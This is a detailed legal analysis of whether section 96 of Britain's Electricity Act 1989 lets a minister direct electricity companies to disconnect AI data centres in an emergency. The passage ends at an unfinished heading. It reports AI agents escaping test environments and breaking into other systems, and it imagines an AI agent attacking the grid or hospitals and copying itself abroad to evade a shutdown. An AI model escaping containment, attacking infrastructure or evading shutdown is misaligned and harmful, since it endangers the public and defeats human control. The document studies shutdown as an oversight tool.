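# Electricity Act directions and AI data centres in Great Britain

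## How electricity reaches a British data centre

Section 96 of the *Electricity Act 1989* lets the Secretary of State, a senior government minister, give binding instructions, called directions, to companies that generate, carry or supply electricity in Great Britain. Parliament did not write the section with AI in mind, but if ministers wanted to stop dangerous AI work in Britain and had no AI statute for doing so, could they do it by directing electricity companies?

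People who expect very fast AI progress ask about Electricity Act directions because they doubt that new legislation would keep up. A model might go from useful to dangerous in months, and an ordinary bill can take longer than that to pass. The most capable models also need data centres that draw as much power as a large town, and electricity is one of the few things they depend on that the British state already has emergency powers over.

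Whether this could work depends partly on which companies are involved in getting electricity from a power station to a data centre's chips, because section 96 applies to only some of them.

### From the power station to the data centre

Section 4 of the Act makes it a criminal offence, punishable by a fine, to carry on certain activities without permission. These include generating electricity to supply premises, taking part in its transmission, distributing it, supplying it, directing its flow over the transmission system, and operating a cable to another country. A company normally gets a licence from Ofgem, the energy regulator, to do any of these things, but it doesn't need one just to use electricity.

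A company can also operate under an exemption instead of a licence, as small generators usually do. The Secretary of State grants exemptions by order, either to one person or to a whole class, and can attach conditions. The Act expressly allows a condition requiring the exemption holder to obey directions from the Secretary of State or the regulator on specified matters, so a company without a licence may still be bound by directions.

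The supply chain starts with a generator, such as a gas power station or a wind farm, whose owner holds a generation licence. Under the Act, storing electricity and later converting the stored energy back into electricity, as batteries do, also counts as generation.

From there the power goes onto the transmission network, the high-voltage lines and substations that carry it over long distances. *Who we are*, by the National Energy System Operator (NESO), lists three companies that own this network: National Grid Electricity Transmission, Scottish Hydro Electric Transmission and SP Energy Networks. Their legal role is to take part in transmission, which the Act defines as making lines and equipment available for the system to use. Co-ordinating and directing the flow of electricity over those lines is a separate activity with its own licence, which NESO holds.

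NESO runs the grid's control room but owns none of the pylons or cables. NESO's *What does the Electricity National Control Centre do?* explains that staff there forecast demand minute by minute and match supply to it second by second. They monitor the grid's frequency, which has to stay close to 50 hertz. If demand rises and generation doesn't, frequency falls. If demand drops, frequency rises, and the control room asks generators to cut back. Its main tool is the balancing mechanism, a market in which companies submit prices every half hour for producing or using more or less electricity, and NESO picks the most cost-effective mix. NESO may also ask large consumers to change how much they use. A data centre of several hundred megawatts would create a balancing problem if it stopped drawing power without warning, so anyone planning to cut one off would want the control room to know first.

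The Energy Act 2023 enabled the creation of NESO, which is publicly owned. The Secretary of State holds its shares, but NESO says the government has no operational control over it. A minister who wanted the control room to do something specific would therefore seem to need a legal power to require it, much as with a private company.

Most customers are connected to the transmission network through a local distribution network. Fourteen distribution network operators take electricity from the transmission network, lower the voltage and carry it over local lines to homes and businesses. Each needs a distribution licence. The Act describes distribution lines as "low voltage", although in England and Wales they operate at up to 132,000 volts. The transmission and distribution companies are the network operators, and they control the switches on their networks.

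The last licensed company is the supplier, which sells the electricity and sends the bill but usually doesn't operate the wires. The Act bars a company from holding a distribution licence together with a supply or generation licence, so the company that sells a data centre its power is separate from the one whose local cable enters the building, even where one parent group owns both. A minister who wanted to cut off a site's power would be concerned mostly with the company that operates the cable.

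A data centre is normally just a customer at the end of this supply chain. Ofgem's *Demand Connections Reform* (2026) gives data centres as an example of "large-scale demand customers", which puts them in the same position as a steelworks. The operator needs no licence to draw power, however much it draws. To cut off a data centre, the minister would therefore instruct a licence holder to stop delivering power, and the data centre operator might have no part in it.

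An operator with its own generators may need a licence or an exemption for them. An operator with private wires between buildings on a campus may be running what the Act calls an exempt distribution system. If so, it has duties such as letting a tenant buy electricity from an outside supplier unless the wires lack the capacity.

The customer may also not be the company doing the AI work. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, distinguishes four types of site. Organisations run enterprise data centres for their own use. Operators of co-location data centres rent space to others. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google build hyperscale sites, and some sites are now specialised for AI. In a co-location building, the AI company could be one tenant among many, and cutting the building's supply would also shut down other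 tenants' servers, such as a bank's.

### Sites that connect straight to the transmission network

A very large data centre can connect directly to the transmission network instead of the distribution network. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *Connecting data centres to the electricity networks*, a developer applies to the local distribution network operator for a distribution connection, but goes through a two-stage national process for a transmission connection. In the first stage, the project gets a place in the queue. In the second, once the developer has shown that it has rights to the land, the project gets an offer with a connection date.

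Most new demand is seeking to connect to the transmission network. According to Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), by June 2025 customers of all kinds had contracts for about 125 GW of future connections, 97 GW of it at transmission level. Ofgem thinks a material part of that queue is speculative, so the total is a poor guide to how much will be built. Data centre projects in the queue range from 1 MW to 1,500 MW. A project connecting to the distribution network can also prompt an assessment of its effect on the transmission system, so NESO is likely to know about large projects at either level.

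A site connected directly to the transmission network still has a supplier. The Act's definition of supply covers electricity that reaches premises from a transmission substation without passing through a distribution system, so selling it requires a licence or an exemption. The site's network company is National Grid in England and Wales, or one of the two transmission companies in Scotland, rather than a distribution network operator.

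National Grid's Dorman Point substation, planned to support data centres on Teesside, should come online by the end of 2029 with an initial capacity of 1,440 megavolt-amperes (Woollacott, 2026, *National Grid plans massive new substation to support Teesside data center plans*). For a data centre, that is nearly 1,440 megawatts.

Ofgem is also considering letting data centre developers build their own high-voltage lines and substations rather than wait for a network operator to do it, which could make some of them network companies as well as customers. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, describes one version in which the developer hands over the equipment and another in which the developer keeps it. For developers who want to keep it, Ofgem is prioritising a new independent transmission owner licence, according to Slaughter and May, another law firm. If a data centre company or its subsidiary took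 such a licence, the minister could direct the licence holder in that capacity. These measures are still proposals, and Ofgem expected to consult on them in autumn 2026.

### Capacity, energy and compute

Capacity and energy both describe how much electricity a data centre takes. Capacity is the most power it can draw at any moment, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Energy is what it uses over a period, in megawatt-hours. A 100 MW data centre running at full capacity for a year would use 100 MW × 8,760 hours, or 876,000 megawatt-hours. If it averaged 60 MW, it would use about 526,000 megawatt-hours, but its capacity would still be 100 MW.

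Clark and colleagues put the capacity of all UK data centres at about 2 GW and their share of the country's electricity consumption at around 2.5%. The two figures are consistent because data centres rarely run at full capacity. Ofgem puts peak demand in Great Britain at 45 GW in 2025/26, so 2 GW is a little over 4% of the peak and a larger share of average demand. If data centres ran at full capacity all year, they would use well over 4% of the electricity. The Teesside substation would initially be able to carry roughly 70% of what all UK data centres together can draw today.

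Capacity is the more useful number for an emergency cut, since it sets an upper limit on the load a network operator would disconnect at once. Neither number measures how much of the load is AI.

Frontier AI compute is the hardware that companies use to train or run the most capable AI models. An electricity meter shows how much power a data centre draws, but not whether that power is used for frontier AI or web hosting. A power cut would affect training a model differently from running one.

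Training is how a company makes a model. Thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting the model's billions of numbers until it gets good at predicting text or completing tasks. The result is a set of files that the company can copy. Running the model means loading a copy onto chips and having it answer users or do work for them.

If the power fails during a training run, the run stops. Engineers save the run's progress regularly, so they can usually resume from the last save, at the same site or at another with enough suitable chips. If the power fails at a site that runs a finished model, the copies there stop, but copies at other sites, which could easily be in another country, keep running.

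Both training and running a model could be dangerous. Someone who fears what the next model will be able to do wants the training run stopped. If the fear is about what a current model is already doing, such as breaking into computer systems, the aim is to stop the copies that are running. The two activities partly overlap, because training now often includes long stretches in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results, while much of the hardware is in effect running the model.

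### Which parts of the UK, and which minister

Section 96 covers England, Wales and Scotland but not Northern Ireland. Under section 113 of the Act, only listed provisions extend to Northern Ireland, and the list includes sections 91 to 95 and section 100 but not section 96. The power therefore doesn't cover a data centre in Belfast, although any UK-wide figure would include it.

Section 96 refers only to "the Secretary of State", which in law can mean any Secretary of State but in practice means the one responsible for energy. *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a Cabinet Office fact sheet, describes how Andy Burnham rearranged several departments after becoming prime minister in July 2026. He split up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had led on AI, and moved AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, along with the AI Security Institute, the government body that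 tests advanced models. The fact sheet lists no change to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which still holds the energy functions.

That department has a new head. Ed Miliband, the previous Energy Secretary, became Foreign Secretary (Prime Minister's Office, *Ministerial Appointments*, 2026). Miatta Fahnbulleh was speaking as Energy Secretary by late September (Fahnbulleh, *Miatta Fahnbulleh addresses party conference for first time as Energy Secretary*, 2026). Esterson (2026), who chairs the House of Commons energy committee, wrote to Fahnbulleh under that title on 30 October.

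So the minister with power over the electricity companies and the officials who know most about AI risk now sit in different departments. A direction aimed at AI work would have to come from the Energy Secretary, presumably on advice from the Cabinet Office. The arrangements for electricity may change again soon. The government promised in its Budget documents to reform "the complex web of institutions that govern the system", and Esterson asks in his letter what it meant.

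## What section 96 of the Electricity Act allows

Section 96 has seven subsections and takes up less than a page. The official online text of the *Electricity Act 1989* records only two changes to the section, both made in September 2012 to add the company that runs the communications network for smart meters. Some changes to the Act have yet to be added to the online text, but the section's wording there is close to what Parliament passed in 1989, and parts of it fit badly with today's licensing rules.

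### The two purposes

Under subsection (1), the Secretary of State can give directions for two purposes. One is to preserve the security of buildings or installations that companies use to generate, transmit or supply electricity, or for connected purposes. For example, a direction could require a company to post guards at a substation. A data centre consumes electricity, so it isn't itself one of these buildings, although a substation or power plant on its land might be.

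The other purpose is to mitigate the effects of a civil emergency. Subsection (7) defines this as a natural disaster or other emergency that, in the minister's opinion, "is or may be likely to disrupt electricity supplies". The emergency can start anywhere, so a flood or a cyberattack could qualify, and the minister only has to think that it may be likely to disrupt supplies. The minister can also act in advance, because the purpose covers any civil emergency "which may occur".

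It's less clear which effects the minister can try to mitigate. Subsection (1) refers to the effects of the emergency, not just its effects on electricity. On a literal reading, once an emergency threatens the power supply, the minister could use a direction to limit other harm it causes. A court might read the words more narrowly, because the section's heading is about preserving the security of electricity supplies (although the heading ends in "etc.").

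National security appears twice in section 96, both times as a reason for keeping a direction secret rather than for giving one. A minister who thought an AI system threatened national security would still have to show that the direction was meant to protect electricity installations or to deal with an emergency that might disrupt supplies.

A direction only has to appear to the minister to be "requisite or expedient" for one of the purposes. "Expedient" means something closer to useful, so the minister doesn't have to show that the direction is strictly necessary. When ministers use their powers under Part I of the Act, which contains the licensing rules, they have to protect the interests of electricity consumers and consider whether their actions are proportionate. Section 96 is in Part III, so on the face of it those duties don't apply. Ordinary public law still applies, and a court could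 strike down a direction that no reasonable minister would give or that really served some other purpose.

### General and particular directions

Subsection (1) allows directions "of a general character". For example, a minister might tell all network operators to keep plans for protecting their control rooms, but leave the details to them. Subsection (2) allows directions to do, or not do, "a particular thing", such as opening, at a given time, the circuit breakers that feed a named site. Both kinds of direction can be given for the same purposes.

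A minister who wanted to cut off a data centre would use subsection (2). This subsection covers prohibitions, so the minister could also forbid a network operator to reconnect the site, or the owner of a nearby power plant to run the plant.

Section 107 of the Act requires directions to be in writing and lets the minister vary or revoke them. Section 96 sets no time limit, so a direction could stay in force until the minister revoked it. The minister needs no approval from a court or from Parliament. The UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026), its plan for sharing out electricity in a long shortage, describes giving a direction as "an administrative act". By contrast, ministers need an Order in Council before they can use the wider powers in the Energy Act 1976 in full.

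The code is also the best public evidence of how UK Government officials read section 96. They think it lets the minister, in principle, direct every affected network operator to carry out rota disconnections, which are planned power cuts that rotate among groups of customers. These customers would be cut off even though they had done nothing wrong. NESO would tell the operators how much demand to shed, and the minister would issue an amended direction if the level or duration had to change.

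Disconnecting a single data centre would differ from the code's approach, which is to try to spread power cuts evenly, with exceptions for critical sites. But subsection (2) doesn't require even treatment, and a direction to disconnect one site is, if anything, a more natural example of "a particular thing" than a national programme of power cuts. The wording seems to allow such a direction if the minister can satisfy one of the purposes.

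### Consulting the company first

The minister must consult a company before giving it either kind of direction. Section 96 makes no exception for urgent cases, but it also sets no minimum period for the consultation. Other parts of the Act do. For example, the minister must publish a notice and allow at least 28 days for comments before granting an exemption from licensing. This difference suggests that a consultation under section 96 can be as short as the emergency requires.

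It is hard to say how short the consultation can be. Courts generally expect a minister to consult while the decision is still open and to give those consulted enough information and time to respond. In a fast-moving emergency, a call with the network operator's senior managers, followed by a written direction an hour later, might be enough, but perhaps not if the minister had already decided and was only informing them. The operator could also have important information, such as that the same circuit feeds a hospital.

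The minister only has to consult the company that will receive the direction. If that company is the network operator, section 96 gives neither the data centre's owner nor its tenants a right to a warning or a hearing.

### Conflicts with other duties

Under subsection (3), a company must carry out a direction despite any other duty imposed on it "by or under" the Act. A valid direction would therefore take priority over duties such as a distribution network operator's duty to connect customers who ask and keep them connected. It would also take priority over duties in licence conditions, which companies accept under the Act. For example, Ofgem's *Electricity System Operator Licence* (2024), held by NESO, forbids undue discrimination between users of the transmission system, and a data centre that lost its connection while its neighbours kept theirs might well complain of discrimination.

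The override doesn't mention contracts. A network operator normally has a connection agreement with the data centre, and the supplier has a contract to sell it power. Section 96 provides no immunity from lawsuits for a company that breaks a contract to obey a direction, and no compensation for the customer. The company could argue that it was legally required to obey, and a court would probably be sympathetic. Many commercial contracts also excuse a party that has to follow a legal order. A cautious network operator might still want the minister to promise to cover its costs.

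The override also does not mention other statutes. A company would still have its duties under health and safety law, for instance, and might need to delay a disconnection until staff could do it safely.

### Parliament and secrecy

Subsection (4) requires the minister to lay a copy of every direction before both Houses of Parliament. It gives no deadline, and neither House gets a vote. Either House can annul many of the regulations and orders that ministers make under the Act, but not directions. MPs could question the minister or pass a critical motion, but the direction would stay in force.

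The minister can also withhold the copy if they decide that disclosure would harm national security or anyone's commercial interests. The second reason could cover many orders, since almost any order to disconnect a named data centre would affect the commercial interests of its owner and of the AI company using it.

Subsection (5) lets the minister ban a person from disclosing "anything done by virtue of this section" by notifying them that disclosure would harm national security or another person's commercial interests. The ban overrides other laws that would require disclosure. Because the commercial interests must be someone else's, the minister couldn't impose the ban on a network operator only to protect that operator's own business.

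"Anything done" seems to cover the consultation as well as the direction. Secrecy would help a minister who feared that a data centre's owner, given a few hours' notice, would copy a dangerous model to another country. The owner could also lose power without the network operator being allowed to explain why.

### Who the minister can direct

Subsection (6) covers every licence holder, including NESO. When Parliament creates a new kind of electricity licence, section 96 extends to its holders without amendment. A load control licence may be next. The UK Government's *Proposed class exemptions from the requirement to hold a load control licence* is part of a plan to license the remote control of smart appliances.

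Section 96 is narrower for people with exemptions. Subsection (6) covers people with an exemption to generate or supply electricity, or to provide smart meter communications, but leaves out people whose only exemption is for distribution or transmission. This is probably because the Act didn't treat distribution as a separate activity until the Utilities Act 2000, and Parliament never updated subsection (6) to match.

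Most exemptions come from the *Electricity (Class Exemptions from the Requirement for a Licence) Order 2001*. In July 2024, the energy minister Michael Shanks signed an amendment, the *Electricity (Class Exemptions from the Requirement for a Licence) (Amendment) Order 2024*. It mainly concerns the cables that link offshore wind turbines to their first substation, and did not change the classes for generation and supply.

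According to the UK Government's guidance *Electricity Generation, Distribution and Supply Licence Exemptions* (2017, revised January 2026), class exemptions apply automatically to anyone who meets the conditions, without any need to apply or to notify the department or Ofgem. The department won't advise individual companies on whether they qualify. A data centre operator could therefore be within section 96 without realising it, and the minister may have no list of such operators to consult in an emergency.

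A data centre operator that buys all its electricity from the grid and uses all of it has no licence or exemption, so the minister can't direct it. A co-location operator may have an exemption, because the 2001 order gives one to people who resell electricity from a licensed supplier. The same exemption covers electricity they generate themselves, for example with a data centre's backup generators, when their normal supply fails temporarily for reasons outside their control. If passing power on to tenants counts as supply, the minister could direct the operator itself to stop. But the law defines supply as supply to "premises". A tenant with its own locked hall seems to have premises, while a customer renting two racks in a shared room probably doesn't.

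### A data centre that generates only for itself

Suppose an AI company owns a data centre with a 300 MW gas plant next to it and uses all the power itself. Section 96 covers the company only if it has a licence or an exemption to generate or supply electricity, so the question is whether it needs one.

There's a good argument that an exemption doesn't authorise a company to generate electricity for its own use. Section 4 of the Act forbids unlicensed generation for the purpose of supplying premises, and in ordinary English a company that uses the electricity it generates isn't supplying anyone. The Act's rules on renewable energy certificates draw the same distinction, listing electricity "consumed by the operator of the generating station" separately from electricity supplied to customers through private wires. If section 4 never applied to the company, it needed no exemption, and it's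 hard to see how an exemption could have authorised it to do anything.

The 2001 order, however, implies that people can supply themselves, because it defines a consumer as a person who receives a supply of electricity, whether or not that person is also the supplier. The order exempts generators that provide no more than 10 MW from a power station, not counting power that goes to a single consumer on the same site who uses all of it there. On this reading, none of the 300 MW plant's power counts towards the limit, so its owner has an exemption to generate and the minister can direct it.

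The order also treats people as generating electricity if they operate equipment that can generate it, even when the equipment is switched off. So the same argument would apply to a data centre's backup diesel generators, and to its backup batteries, since storage counts as generation.

The first argument is legally stronger, because a definition in an order can't normally widen the Act that authorises the order. But the second fits how the order seems meant to work, and a court hearing the case during an emergency might be reluctant to find that the minister was powerless. A minister could reasonably try the second argument, but it would be unwise to make a plan that depends on it.

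The doubt mostly disappears if a separate company owns the plant, because that company generates electricity to supply someone else. The 2001 order exempts on-site supply to a single customer with no upper limit, and supply to a group of unrelated customers up to 100 MW in total. To supply such a group with more than 100 MW, the company would probably need a supply licence. Section 96 would cover the company in all of these cases. Whether the minister can stop a data centre's power plant could therefore depend on which company in a corporate group owns it.

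### A campus with private wires

If several data centres share a campus, a company whose only role is to own the cables between them is distributing electricity, so it needs a licence or an exemption. The 2001 order exempts anyone who distributes power only to non-domestic customers, again with no upper limit, so the company could carry hundreds of megawatts without a licence.

Section 96 doesn't cover this company, because the company's only exemption is for distribution. If it also sold power to the other buildings under an exemption, the section would cover it as a supplier. The minister could then apparently also direct it to open switches on its private wires, since subsection (2) doesn't limit the "particular thing" to the exempt activity.

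The gap has a limited effect. The minister could still direct the licensed network operator outside the campus to cut off the whole private network, and could probably direct any company generating electricity on the campus for its neighbours. But the minister couldn't order the owner of the private wires to isolate one building and leave the rest running.

The minister could close the gap before any emergency by making compliance with directions a condition of the exemption. The current conditions for distributors in the 2001 order mostly require them to give information to Ofgem and keep separate accounts. To add a condition, the minister would have to give notice and allow at least 28 days for comments, consult Scottish ministers if it applied in Scotland, and make an order that either House could annul.

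### A generator that also exports

If the 300 MW plant sells some of its power to the grid, its owner is clearly generating electricity to supply other people and needs either a licence or an exemption. Section 96 applies in either case, so the amount the plant exports affects which of these the owner needs, but not the minister's power to direct the plant.

The limits still help in working out whether a plant has a licence or an exemption. A plant can provide up to 10 MW under the exemption for small generators, or up to 50 MW if its declared net capacity is below 100 MW. Declared net capacity is roughly the most power a plant can keep producing without damage, minus what the plant itself uses. Power that the data centre uses on site doesn't count under the 2001 order, so a 300 MW plant that exports 8 MW is exempt, but one that exports 60 MW normally needs a licence. A 90 MW plant could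 export 45 MW without a licence. Some plants connected in September 2000 have a higher limit. The minister can also grant individual exemptions, though the department generally considers these only for plants below 100 MW.

Subsection (2) does not limit a direction to the exported power. On its face, it allows the minister to order the owner to shut down the whole plant, including the part that feeds the data centre.

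Real sites will be less clear-cut than these examples. *A Touch of Class*, the law firm CMS's account of a government consultation on the exemptions, notes that companies found the terms "on-site" and "private wire" hard to interpret. A minister acting in a hurry would do better to start by directing a licensed network operator, whose status is beyond dispute, and to direct the data centre's own generators only as a second step, because that carries more legal risk.

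### What happens if a company refuses

Section 107 of the Act creates a duty to carry out any direction given under the Act, but section 96 doesn't make refusal a crime. This is odd, because under section 98 a company can be fined for failing without a reasonable excuse to send the minister statistics. The UK Government's *Fuel Security Code* covers directions about power stations and their fuel under sections 34 and 35, and disobeying one of those is also an offence.

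Ofgem may not be able to help much either. It can enforce licence conditions and the other legal duties listed in Schedule 6A to the Act. That schedule, *Provisions imposing obligations enforceable as relevant requirements* (2018), included transmission companies' general duties under section 9 and some rules on helping disadvantaged customers, as well as the renewables rules for all licence holders. Regulations from 2024 add a paragraph to it. Section 96 doesn't appear to be on the list. If it isn't, Ofgem couldn't use its ordinary enforcement powers against a company just for ignoring a direction.

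The minister would probably have to ask a court to order the company to comply. If the company defied the order, it could face fines for contempt, and its directors could face prison. Courts can hear urgent applications within hours, but the company could use the hearing to argue that the direction was unlawful.

This is unlikely to matter for a network operator, which depends on its regulator's goodwill and has little reason to fight for one customer. A data centre operator that received a direction about its own generators would have much more to lose by obeying, and under a class exemption it would have no licence at risk. Enforcement is therefore weakest against such an operator, and the minister's legal power to direct it is also most doubtful.

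### NESO's national security condition

The minister has a separate power to direct NESO, which does have national security as a ground. Condition B4 of NESO's licence, in Ofgem's November 2024 version, applies when the minister thinks a national security risk may harm the energy system or "the continuity of essential services". The minister must also think a direction is in the interest of national security. The direction can require NESO to act, refrain from acting or hand over information.

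Condition B4 covers some situations that section 96 doesn't. For example, a threat to hospitals or phone networks might qualify even if electricity supplies were safe. The condition also contains no duty to consult NESO or to lay the direction before Parliament. Because obeying a direction is a licence condition, Ofgem could enforce it as it does other licence conditions.

Ofgem's *Reasons and effects* (2024), which explains the licence, describes the condition as new and notes that NESO's gas planning licence has an equivalent. It gives little reason for the condition beyond setting out how NESO should respond to national security directions. Officials may have seen that section 96 had no national security ground and wanted one for the new system operator, but Ofgem doesn't say so.

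Condition B4 binds only NESO, which owns no cables or substations. To cut off a data centre, NESO would have to ask a network operator to open the switches, or instruct it under the Grid Code, the technical rules for using the transmission network. The condition gives NESO no extra authority over network operators. It relieves NESO only of conflicting licence obligations, while a section 96 direction also takes priority over duties in the Act.

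### Whether anyone has used section 96

A web search found no published section 96 direction, but that is weak evidence that none exists. Copies laid before Parliament may not appear in a search, and the minister can withhold a direction from Parliament and forbid the company to mention it.

The evidence is weakest for directions about protecting buildings and installations. A minister would want to keep an order to strengthen security at a particular substation secret from terrorists or a hostile state, so ministers could have given several such orders since 1989 without the public knowing.

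Large power cuts would be much harder to hide. Britain hasn't had a national programme of rota disconnections since the 1970s, before the Act existed, so it's fairly safe to conclude that no minister has used section 96 for one. If a direction cut off a single data centre, its customers would notice the outage straight away, but they might take it for an ordinary fault.

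## Whether an AI emergency would meet the legal test

To cut off a data centre under section 96, the minister would need five things to be true at once:

1. There is an emergency, or one may occur.
2. The minister thinks it is or may be likely to disrupt electricity supplies.
3. Cutting the data centre's supply would mitigate the emergency's effects.
4. Section 96 covers the company that receives the direction.
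5. The minister has consulted that company.

The general rules that courts apply to ministers' decisions are mostly settled, but there seems to be no reported judgment on section 96 itself. A judge could therefore disagree with the legal analysis of AI emergencies that follows.

The last two premises are the easiest to establish. Section 96 clearly covers a direction to a licensed network operator. Consultation could be quick, and some of it could happen in advance. An older edition of the government's emergency code, published by NESO, provides for consulting network operators and generators about changes to the code. If a minister consulted network operators now on a draft direction to disconnect a large data centre, there would be less to discuss in an emergency.

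The first three premises depend on what has gone wrong, and four cases give quite different answers:

- An AI system in a British data centre attacks the grid.
- An AI system attacks hospitals or banks and leaves electricity alone.
- A company is training a model that ministers fear nobody will be able to control, but there is no attack.
- Data centres use so much electricity that they threaten to cause a shortage.

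The first two are plausible. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) reports that AI agents from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped test environments and broke into other companies' systems. The Labour MP Alex Sobel raised AI cyberattacks and the development of superintelligent AI in a June 2026 debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). He told MPs there was "no big red button" for shutting down a dangerous data centre, which is true in the sense that Parliament has never designed one.

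### Using a power for the purpose of its Act

A court can strike down a decision if the minister used a power for a purpose Parliament didn't intend. In the leading case, the House of Lords' *Padfield and Others v. Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1968), dairy farmers in south-east England had complained about the prices the Milk Marketing Board paid them. The minister could have sent the complaint to an investigating committee but refused, and his officials wrote that he had "unfettered discretion" to refuse.

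Lord Reid, one of the judges, disagreed. He held that Parliament must have meant the minister to use the discretion to promote "the policy and objects of the Act", and that courts work out what those are by reading the Act as a whole. The ministry's letters weakened its case considerably, because Lord Reid thought the reasons in them rested on a misreading of the Act. Anyone challenging a section 96 direction would likewise start with the emails and briefing papers behind it.

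A direction isn't lawful just because it happens to help the electricity system. Local Government Lawyer's *Threads of steel* describes how Lord Justice Laws applied *Padfield* in a case against Braintree council in 2000. On his approach, the court looks at what the decision-maker was trying to achieve, and a decision can be unlawful even if it was capable of promoting the Act's policy. So a minister who cut off a data centre only out of fear of its AI couldn't defend the decision by pointing out that it also eased pressure on the grid on an evening when supply was tight.

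Ministers often have several reasons for a decision. In a 1980s case about a London education authority's advertising campaign, the High Court asked whether an unlawful purpose had materially influenced the decision. A minister could therefore act on concerns about both AI and electricity, but the decision would be vulnerable to legal challenge if the electricity reason was an afterthought.

### How far courts accept the minister's opinion

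Section 96 makes the minister's opinion part of the definition of a civil emergency. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, the House of Lords held that courts can review a power even when it depends on the minister being "satisfied" of something. They can ask whether the minister had evidence, understood the law and made reasonable inquiries. Judges have disowned the approach taken in *Liversidge v Anderson*, a wartime case in which the Lords let the Home Secretary detain a man without showing a court the grounds.

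The evidence doesn't have to amount to proof, though. In *U3 v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), a case about a woman who had lost her British citizenship on national security grounds, the UK Supreme Court explained that a minister assessing a risk doesn't have to show that each underlying fact is more likely true than not. In an example the court took from an earlier case, air-raid wardens in 1940 receive five unconfirmed reports of possible enemy bombers. They can't prove that any of the reports is true, but they can reasonably sound the alarm.

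In an AI emergency, a minister might learn of odd commands at a substation and internet traffic that seems to come from a particular data centre, and get a worried call from the AI company. None of this evidence would need to be conclusive.

The UK Supreme Court also held that judges reviewing national security decisions should give "very considerable weight" to the minister's view. Ministers have expert advice that judges lack, and they answer to Parliament and voters for public safety. In Shamima Begum's case in 2021, the Supreme Court criticised the Court of Appeal for making its own assessment of national security without relevant evidence and preferring it to the Home Secretary's.

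An Energy Secretary would get some of this benefit, but maybe not all of it. The Home Secretary's decisions draw on the Security Service's long experience of terrorism. Nobody has comparable experience of uncontrollable AI, and experts disagree about how likely it is. The Energy Secretary would be in a better position with written advice from the AI Security Institute on what the model might do and from NESO on what that would mean for the grid.

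Courts also defer much less to ministers on what an Act means. They might accept the minister's estimate of how likely an attack on the grid is, but they would decide for themselves whether "civil emergency" includes an attack on banks, and whether a company has the exemption that would bring it within section 96.

The words "requisite or expedient" give the minister more freedom. In *The Attorney General of Canada v Hallet and Carey Limited and Another* (1952), the Privy Council in London considered a Canadian law that let the government do what it thought "necessary or advisable". The government had used the law to transfer privately held oats and barley to the Canadian Wheat Board. The law didn't mention taking property, but the Privy Council upheld the order because the wording gave the government a very wide choice of methods. Section 96 doesn't mention disconnecting customers, so the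 decision is a useful precedent for a minister, although it doesn't bind British courts.

Section 96 gives the minister a wide choice of methods, but only for the purpose it sets. In *Minister of Health v The King ex parte Yaffe* (1931), Lord Thankerton treated a minister's delegated power to make law as limited, and treated the courts as able to decide whether the minister had stayed within those limits unless Parliament expressly excluded their review. Section 96 contains no such exclusion.

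### The broad and narrow readings

The best argument for a broad reading is that the wording sets few limits on the kind of emergency, how soon it might come or which of its effects the minister can mitigate. Parliament could have limited the last of these to "effects on electricity supplies" but didn't. The wording also leaves the minister to judge whether electricity supplies are at risk.

Courts regularly apply old Acts to new technology, so it also doesn't matter much that nobody was thinking about AI in 1989. In 2003, the House of Lords held that a 1990 Act on human embryos covered embryos created by cloning, a method that Parliament hadn't foreseen. This approach suits emergency powers especially well, because people write them for events they can't predict.

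The best reply is that only the link to electricity separates a civil emergency under section 96 from any other emergency. Almost any disaster could eventually disrupt the power supply, if enough engineers fell ill or enough phone networks failed. If that were sufficient, the link would exclude hardly any emergencies, and courts try to avoid interpretations that make statutory words redundant.

Ministers also had a general emergency power in 1989, under the Emergency Powers Act 1920. Regulations made under it lapsed after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approved them. Parliament seems unlikely to have put a second general emergency power, with no vote and no time limit, among the miscellaneous provisions of an electricity Act. The UK Government's own emergency code describes section 96 as a power for emergencies that disrupt or may disrupt electricity supplies. The code doesn't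 bind a court, but it would make it harder for a minister to argue for a wider power.

The two sides are partly arguing about different words. The narrow reading is more convincing on which emergencies count, and a court would probably require a real link to electricity. Once that link exists, the broad reading is more convincing on which effects count. If an AI attack hit the grid and hospitals together, it would be odd to make the minister ignore the hospitals when deciding what to do. A cautious minister would still justify the direction by its benefits for electricity alone, in case a court took the narrow view on both questions.

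### An AI system attacks the grid

Suppose NESO detects hostile commands reaching substations, and investigators trace them to an AI agent in a data centre in Slough. This is an emergency, and a court would almost certainly accept that it may disrupt supplies.

The third premise needs more evidence. If the agent has already copied itself abroad, or if the data centre is only relaying traffic from elsewhere, cutting the power may do little. But the minister doesn't have to show that the cut would end the attack. Slowing the attack for a few hours while engineers secure the substations would mitigate its effects, and so would removing one of several sites the agent is using.

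The minister could also give a direction to preserve the security of installations that companies use to transmit electricity, which doesn't require a civil emergency. No court seems to have decided whether "security" in section 96 includes protection from hacking as well as from intruders, but it would be surprising if it didn't, because staff control so much of a modern substation remotely.

This is the strongest of the three cases that involve dangerous AI. The minister's main legal risk would be overlooking a simpler option, such as asking the data centre operator to switch off the servers or having the site's internet connection blocked.

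### An AI system attacks hospitals or banks

The second premise fails if an attack has nothing to do with electricity, even if the attack is plainly an emergency and turning off the machines behind it might save lives. An attack that shuts down hospital computers across the country could be such a case.

The minister would have to find a real link to electricity. One might exist if the AI system had also been probing energy companies, or if it had breached the hospitals through software that network operators also use. Under the air-raid reasoning, the minister would need only a real possibility that the attack would spread to the grid. With evidence like this, the case would start to resemble the early stage of an attack on the grid.

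A vaguer link to electricity probably wouldn't meet the test. A minister could argue that an attack on banks might stop electricity suppliers paying generators, which might then stop generating. This is conceivable, but only if the banking failure lasted a long time and others did little in response. If the briefing papers contained twenty pages about hospitals and only a paragraph about electricity, a court might well conclude that the minister was using an electricity power to deal with something else.

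Condition B4 of NESO's licence fits this case better, but it binds only NESO. The shutdown clause in *Alex Sobel's amendment* would have avoided the problem because its trigger was an "AI security or operational emergency", which did not have to involve electricity.

### A training run that ministers fear

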